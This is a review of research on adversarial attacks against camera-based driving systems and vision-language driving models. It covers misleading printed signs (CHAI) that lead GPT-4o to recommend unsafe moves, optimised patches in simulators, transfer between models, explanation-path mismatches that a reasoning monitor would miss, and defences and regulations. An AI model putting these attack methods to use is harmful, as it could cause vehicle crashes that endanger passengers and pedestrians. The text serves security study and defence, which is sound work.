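In drone landing with GPT-4o, CHAI was about ten times as effective as SceneTAP, the largest advantage that Burbano and colleagues report. In the driving task, CHAI succeeded only about 1.5 times as often as SceneTAP with GPT-4o and 1.1 times as often with InternVL. However, SceneTAP had the advantage of knowing the exact image. On street photographs that the search had not used, CHAI's success rate stayed at 82% with GPT-4o. It was 51% with InternVL, but InternVL chose the attacker's action in 33% of those photographs even without a sign.

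The study's only physical evidence comes from the robotic vehicle. A second small vehicle blocked its way, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers photographed the scene with the vehicle's camera in different positions and lighting, and checked which command the model gave. The results are strong evidence that a printed sign can change a model's command, but weaker evidence about how often a full-size car would crash. For the runs without an attack, the researchers removed both the sign and the object that carried it, so they did not test a blank sign or one with harmless text.

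### Read correctly, wrongly obeyed

In the CHAI tests, GPT-4o read the misleading sign correctly, unlike a detector that reads a 30 km/h sign as 80 because of a sticker. The model's output described a vehicle ahead with a sign on it and included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision. It still recommended moving forward, because the sign suggested that this was safe.

Better text recognition would not prevent this error and might make it more common. CHAI was more successful on new images with GPT-4o, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to that model's better text recognition. The attack also worked with signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which some bystanders would not understand. In one example, GPT-4o followed the attacker's sign even though a real stop sign was in view.

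Depth does not help detect this attack, just as it does not help with stickers on a real sign. Context should expose the attack, since no genuine sign would direct a car into pedestrians. The model described that context but gave the sign more weight.

An ordinary adversarial patch, which has no readable message, did much worse in the same study. For the drone-landing task, Burbano and colleagues optimised such a patch with full access to another model, LLaVA. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image, and 40% when it covered 64%.

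### Patches on bus shelters and billboards

Patches worked far better against three models built for driving. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested the patches in the CARLA driving simulator. In one scene, a car travelling at 30 km/h approached a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and a patch on a bus shelter's advertising panel was meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, the car drove along a highway at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a patch on a billboard was meant to make the model recommend turning right, towards the barrier.

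For each patch, the researchers started from random noise and sent about 6,000 queries to a model. They kept changing the patch to bring the model's answer closer in meaning to a target sentence, such as one saying that the road was clear.

| Model | Unsafe advice without a patch | Unsafe advice at the crosswalk | Unsafe advice on the highway | Frames in which the model mentioned the pedestrian, without and with the patch |
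|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% → 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7% → 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6% → 48.2% |

These patches seem to have acted in two ways. Often the model left the pedestrian out of its description, much as a detector misses a hidden object. In other frames, it mentioned the pedestrian but still gave unsafe advice. LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames and gave unsafe advice in 68.4%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6%. On the highway, it mentioned the barrier in 52.1% of frames, and the overlap was at least 33.8%. The true overlap may be smaller in both cases, because the researchers searched the descriptions for keywords, and a sentence saying that there were no pedestrians would also have counted as a mention.

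The bad advice lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row, taken half a second apart, so waiting for a few frames to agree would not have stopped it. However, the longest average, 7.8 frames on the highway, is hard to reconcile with the set-up. The patch became visible from about 80 metres away, and a car at 85 km/h covers that distance in 3.4 seconds, which is only enough time for seven frames.

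The patches' small size is another reason for caution. Ten metres from the crosswalk, the patch took up 5% to 7% of the image's width and less than 1% of its area. It was far smaller than the patch that succeeded only 10% of the time in the drone-landing test. Differences between the models and tasks may explain the gap. Fernandez and colleagues call their patches physically realisable but did not print any. A printed patch in front of a real camera would be a much better test.

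Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, covered a whole simulated vehicle with a pattern instead. With full access to Dolphins, they corrupted its planning answers in 78% of cases but its perception answers in only 28%. A random pattern had no effect on either. This also suggests that a model can describe a scene correctly and still plan badly. However, the attack weakened as the camera angle became shallower, and the simulated camera looked down on the vehicle at 22.5 to 67.5 degrees, whereas a following car's camera would be almost level.

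### Patches made for a different model

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, which appeared in April 2026, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested whether such patches transfer by making one for each of the same three models and trying it on the other two, again only in simulation. The table gives the success rates at the crosswalk.

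| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Fernandez and colleagues define the transfer rate as a patch's success on a new model divided by its success on the model it was made for. They report rates of 73% to 91% and suggest that transfer is strongest between Dolphins and LeapVAD because both use vision encoders based on CLIP, a model that links images with text.

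The reported transfer rate from LeapVAD to OmniDrive is 85%, but by the paper's definition it is 72.1 / 71.7, or 101%. The highway results contain the same error. Patches therefore transferred even better than reported, which strengthens the main finding. But the patch worked as well on OmniDrive as on LeapVAD, its original target, even though the two models have different types of encoder. This weakens the case that patches transfer because of a shared encoder.

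Each result comes from five simulated drives with 8 to 12 frames each, so differences of a few percentage points between models mean little. Combining the predictions of several models reduced the attacks' success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points, but the attacks still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time. Neither patch study reports a test with an ordinary advertisement in the same place, which would show how much of the effect came from the optimised pattern.

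Attacks that edit the video can also transfer between models. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) used a substitute model to alter recorded driving videos. On one collection of videos, the attack succeeded 84.2% of the time against the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL and 46.2% of the time against Dolphins. The attack is purely digital, and success meant changing the model's description rather than causing a dangerous action.

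### When the reasoning and the path disagree

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that attacks are easier to detect when a model explains its decisions and a monitor can read the explanations. They attacked two versions of Alpamayo by corrupting the text command that the model receives along with its camera images. They changed capital letters, scrambled words and mistyped characters in ways that faulty speech recognition might produce. They left the camera images unchanged, so this is a digital attack on the text input, not a sign or patch attack.

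In tests on 195 recorded scenes, the attacker could try many corruptions, and an attack counted as successful if any of them worked. Attacks changed a chosen part of the older model's reasoning in 76% to 89% of cases and its path in 34%. They succeeded less often against the newer version, which had additional training by reinforcement learning, with rates of 42% to 63% for reasoning and 12% for the path.

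The researchers also let the models drive in a simulator, where small errors can build up. They applied one random corruption at each step, without searching for the most effective one. The older model's path deviated substantially in 72% of 50 scenes, and the newer model's in 48%.

The changes in the explanation were only weakly correlated with the changes in the path. Sometimes the explanation changed but the path hardly did. In other cases the car left its path while the explanation stayed almost the same, so a monitor that read only the explanation would miss the failure. GPT-4o's explanation for obeying the sign may also not describe how it reached its command.

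Alpamayo largely ignored malicious instructions written in clean text. Teymoorianfard and colleagues put these instructions in the command, not on a sign in the camera image, so the result does not show how Alpamayo would respond to CHAI. A simple program that corrected the spelling and formatting of commands cut the attacks' overall success rate against the older model's reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%, but it would not protect against a misleading sign.

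### Defences that look for altered images

*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defends the camera input. A network tries to reconstruct the image block by block, and does badly on patterns unlike those it learned from. If the errors are concentrated in one area, the program treats that area as a patch and greys it out. If they are spread across the whole image, the program classifies them as added noise and adds words to the driving model's instruction to redirect its attention.

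The gains were small. Dolphins' average score on altered images of traffic signs, as graded by another language model, rose from 52.5% to 56.3%. Dolphins often answered badly even without an attack, scoring only 55.6%. The detector classified images as clean, patched or noisy with 72% accuracy. All these tests used existing images and videos, not a car.

NutVLM detects unusual image patterns but does not check whether a sign makes sense, so it might miss a CHAI sign, which is ordinary lettering on a plain background. If it did grey out such signs, it might also grey out genuine temporary ones. Burbano and colleagues make a similar objection to filtering out all text, since a car needs to read signs held by road workers. Accepting only authenticated instructions would not work on a public street either, because no one can identify in advance everyone who might need to direct the car.

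Another approach uses a vision-language model to train a smaller sign classifier. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests this on photographs of a real speed-limit sign with printed patches, taken at four distances, using four types of classifier. The classifiers were right in 12 of 16 cases with this training and 6 of 16 without it. The improvement is promising, but the test used only one sign, at distances of less than 5 metres. The training also helps only with reading an altered sign, not with deciding whether to obey it.

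### Whether these models can recognise a fake

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether a language-based driving model can tell a projected pedestrian, a person on a poster or a stop sign in an advertisement from the real thing. There is therefore little direct evidence for or against the hope that such models can supply the missing judgement of context.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test, and studied whether models can tell helpful instructions on signs from misleading ones. A sign telling a car to turn right is helpful if it leads around a roadblock, irrelevant if it belongs to a car park, and dangerous if it points towards a cliff. The words are the same in each case, so the model has to judge them from the scene.

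One study gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, user instructions that conflicted with text in the image. The models often ignored the text, even though they could read it. Those with better spatial perception were more likely to follow harmful text than helpful text. The main test cases involved image editing and household robots, although the dataset also covers driving.

Two differences between the tests may explain why these models often ignored signs while CHAI had high success rates. These models already had an instruction to follow, whereas DriveLM, in CHAI's test, had only been asked what to do. CHAI also optimised its signs. A driving model with a firm instruction might resist a false sign better, but it might also drive past a genuine warning that the road is closed.

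Chang and colleagues separated perception from decision-making. In their defence, several models together assess whether the text in a scene is reliable before the system acts on it. This defence preserved more than 95% of the helpful instructions and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%, while six existing defences lost many helpful instructions.

A similar experiment could test how well a driving model tells fakes from real objects. It would show the model real pedestrians and projected ones, as well as stop signs held by crossing guards and stop signs printed in advertisements, and count how often the model accepted a fake or rejected a real object.

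## Whether a perception error becomes a driving error

Most published success rates for these attacks measure wrong detections, wrong distances or wrong answers, not crashes. A wrong detection leads to a crash only if it lasts long enough to mislead the tracker, the planner acts on it, no other sensor or rule corrects it, and the car or its driver has too little room to recover.

### Two approaches to a stop sign

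In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs with adversarial patterns, filmed them from a real road and measured how often detectors found them at each distance. The table gives their results for the YOLO v5 detector with the published FTE attack pattern and with their own redesign of it.

| Distance to the sign | Frames in which the sign was detected, published pattern | Frames in which the sign was detected, redesigned pattern |
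|---|---|---|
| 30–35 m | 3.9% | 0% |
| 25–30 m | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| 20–25 m | 88.2% | 6.6% |
| 15–20 m | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 95.7% |

Suppose a car is travelling at 35 mph (15.6 metres per second) and needs 20 metres to stop. Its camera takes 20 frames per second, so the car covers 5 metres in about six frames. As in Baidu's Apollo, its tracker starts tracking an object after detecting it in four frames in a row and drops it after missing it in six frames in a row.

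With the published pattern, the detector misses the sign in nearly every frame beyond 30 metres and in about half the frames from 30 to 25 metres. In the next six frames, it typically misses only one. If it misses the first, the next four detections start a track about 21 metres from the sign, and the car stops in time. The tracker deletes a track only after six misses in a row, so a few later misses make no difference.

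With the redesigned pattern, the detector finds the sign in only about one frame in 15 between 25 and 20 metres, so it almost never makes four detections in a row. Detection improves closer to the sign, and the tracker usually starts a track by about 12 metres. If the car brakes just as hard from there, it crosses the stop line at about 10 metres per second (36 km/h).

Speed matters because a slower car can brake later and still stop in time. In simulation, the redesigned pattern made the car run the stop sign in all ten runs at 35 mph, eight of ten at 30 mph, and none at 25 mph.

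The car could still stop if it uses a map or, like some production cars, remembers signs it has detected. The driver could also read the sign and brake. But even a driver who reacts in one second must decide to brake 36 metres before the line, 16 metres before the last point at which the car itself could brake in time. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake may therefore be too late.

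### Attacks that fooled the detector but not the car

In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues tested the published patterns from three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) on four detectors. They put the measured detection rates into a simulator with a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers. The patterns hid the stop sign in 5% to 71% of frames on average, but the simulated car never ran it at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

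The 71% figure for RP2 against YOLO v2 exaggerates the contrast. It includes every distance up to 45 metres, but this detector never found an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Within 20 metres, the average was about 35%. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* still cited the higher figure in 2026 as a reason to test attacks on complete vehicles.

Wang and colleagues blamed the failures partly on how the attackers had optimised their patterns. Earlier methods gave every apparent size of the sign equal weight, but the sign looks small to the camera for much longer than it looks large. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide grows from 19 to 25 pixels as the car drives from 40 to 30 metres away, and from 38 to 75 pixels between 20 and 10 metres, though both stretches take the same number of frames. Earlier methods also optimised for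 distances at which the car could no longer stop. Correcting both problems raised the rate of stop-sign violations by about 70 percentage points on average.

The zero violations also applied only to stop signs. When the researchers tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs before any redesign and in 82% afterwards. The study is therefore good evidence that a detector's error rate can be misleading, but it does not show that hiding attacks are harmless.

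The simulation may also have made the attacks look weaker than they are. It dropped detections at random in each frame, but real misses probably cluster, which would make long runs of misses more likely. However, two conditions favored the attacker, who knew the detector's internals and faced a simulated car with no lidar check.

### How later stages stop or amplify an error

A tracker can also make a small error worse. Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby vehicle's label from "car" to "motorcycle" in recorded drives. The tracker treated the two as different objects, so after half a second it deleted the car's track and its history. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the system stopped forecasting the car's movement even though it still detected a vehicle there. The researchers inserted the false labels directly into the data, so this shows a weakness in the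 software rather than a complete physical attack.

Other software in a self-driving car can stop a perception error from affecting how it drives. In one earlier attack, objects placed around a parked car made a prediction model forecast that the parked car would move, which could cause needless braking. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attack would fail on Apollo, which does not forecast movement for stationary cars. Researchers who connect a few models to imitate a driving system can easily leave out a rule like this.

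### Three driving agents in the CARLA simulator

End-to-end systems may have no separate tracker to filter out errors. *AD²* noted in February 2026 that researchers had done very little closed-loop testing of attacks on these systems. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what its camera records next.

In November 2025, Wong, Li and colleagues published one such evaluation, *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*. They attacked three driving agents, which are programs that turn sensor data into steering, throttle and braking. They chose open-source entries from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition held in a driving simulator, and ran them without changing their code.

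All three agents use cameras without lidar. Rails outputs driving commands directly. NEAT and TCP predict waypoints, which are points the car should pass through, and a PID controller converts these into commands. The controller corrects the car's course using the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. NEAT and TCP also have a GPS rule that steers the car towards the planned route if the direction of the waypoints differs too much from the direction of the next point on that route.

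The attacker had full access to each agent's model but could not alter its other software or its GPS data. Wong and colleagues drove the agents through the chosen locations, recorded the camera images and used them to optimise the patches. Stopping patches were meant to make the model brake or place its waypoints close to the car. Steering patches were meant to send the car into the opposing lane on a straight road, or make it go straight on at a right turn.

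The researchers used the Leaderboard's measures, including whether the car completed its route and stayed in its lane. They also recorded each model's output separately from the commands sent to the car. When no patches were present, all three agents drove both routes without an infraction.

| Agent | Stopping patch | Steering patch, effect on the model | Steering patch, effect on the car | What prevented harm |
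|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Car stopped | Wrong steering angle | Stayed in lane | GPS rule |
| NEAT | Car stopped | Weaker right turn | Completed the turn | GPS rule and probably the PID controller |
| Rails | Car stopped | Not reported | Not reported | Not applicable |

The stopping patch gave the same result in all three runs with TCP. A patch of random noise did not stop the car, so the optimised pattern mattered, not just having something odd on the road.

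To find out why the steering patches failed, Wong and colleagues replaced the models' steering angle with a constant false one. The GPS rule still kept both cars in their lanes. When the researchers switched the rule off, the patch made TCP leave its lane, but NEAT still completed the turn. A constant false angle pushed NEAT out of its lane without the rule, so its controller probably resists a weak or brief error but not a lasting one. The researchers calculated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

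The GPS rule uses context by comparing the model's output with a known route. A route shows where the car should go but not whether somebody is standing in the way, so a similar rule could not safely cancel braking. This may be why the stopping attacks were so much more successful. Wong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which such rules caused driving errors without an attack. An attacker who could also send false GPS signals might use the rule to cause such errors deliberately.

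The evaluation covered only two locations, and the researchers switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches. Steering results for Rails would have been especially useful, because it has neither waypoints nor a GPS rule.

*Off the Rails* (2026) tested four newer end-to-end planners on recorded driving data. On one drive, a fixed patch raised the collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planners and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third. All of these rates are multiples of one-twelfth, so each increase may be only two extra collisions. The paper reports a 100% attack success rate for all four planners, but a random texture also reached 100% on one of them without changing that planner's collision rate. Changing the camera images directly led to a collision rate of 38.4%, compared with 13.6% for the patch.

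### Evidence from public roads

Ordinary drivers have encountered similar errors without an attacker, as when a Tesla braked for a stop sign on a billboard. These incidents show that a misleading image can affect a privately owned car on a public road, but they do not show whether anyone has caused such an error deliberately. A deliberate attack could be hard to recognise because the driver might report only that the car braked for no reason.

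UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, could help reveal attacks. It requires manufacturers to equip vehicles so that attempted and successful cyberattacks can be analysed, and to report new ones to the approval authority at least once a year. However, a manufacturer might not classify a projected image of a pedestrian as a cyberattack.

### What approval rules and consumer tests require

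Regulation No. 155 requires the manufacturer to assess the risks to the vehicle, protect against those it identifies and test its protections before approval. The authority then tests a sample of the measures, focusing on high risks. The regulation does not prescribe a test with projections, altered signs or adversarial patches.

The manufacturer's assessment must cover a list of threats in Annex 5, as well as "any other relevant risk". The list includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect, such as by placing a magnet near a gearbox sensor. It does not mention deceptive images. For some kinds of data manipulation, UNECE suggests comparing information from different sources, which is the same idea as checking a camera against lidar.

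A manufacturer must still consider risks that Annex 5 does not list. In 2022, a UN working party noted a workshop's conclusion that the annex should not become a checklist, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022). A manufacturer that identifies projected pedestrians as a relevant risk therefore has to protect against them, but the regulation largely lets the manufacturer and the authority decide whether the risk is relevant.

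In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The March drafts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a reasoned argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring of cars in use, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. A compulsory test for one specific kind of fake is therefore less likely, although an authority could still ask how the safety case deals with that fake.

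Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, made its tests more varied in 2026 because cars that do well under ideal conditions can do worse after small, realistic changes. About 10% of the score for avoiding frontal and lane-departure collisions now depends on "robustness layers" that add such changes, according to *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* by Palao, Schram and colleagues.

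For frontal collisions, Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies changes such as a faster pedestrian, a nearby bin or parked SUV, and oncoming headlights at night, but no deceptive images. The tests reward braking for a solid pedestrian dummy. A laboratory could also project an image of a pedestrian onto the same track and record whether the car brakes for it.
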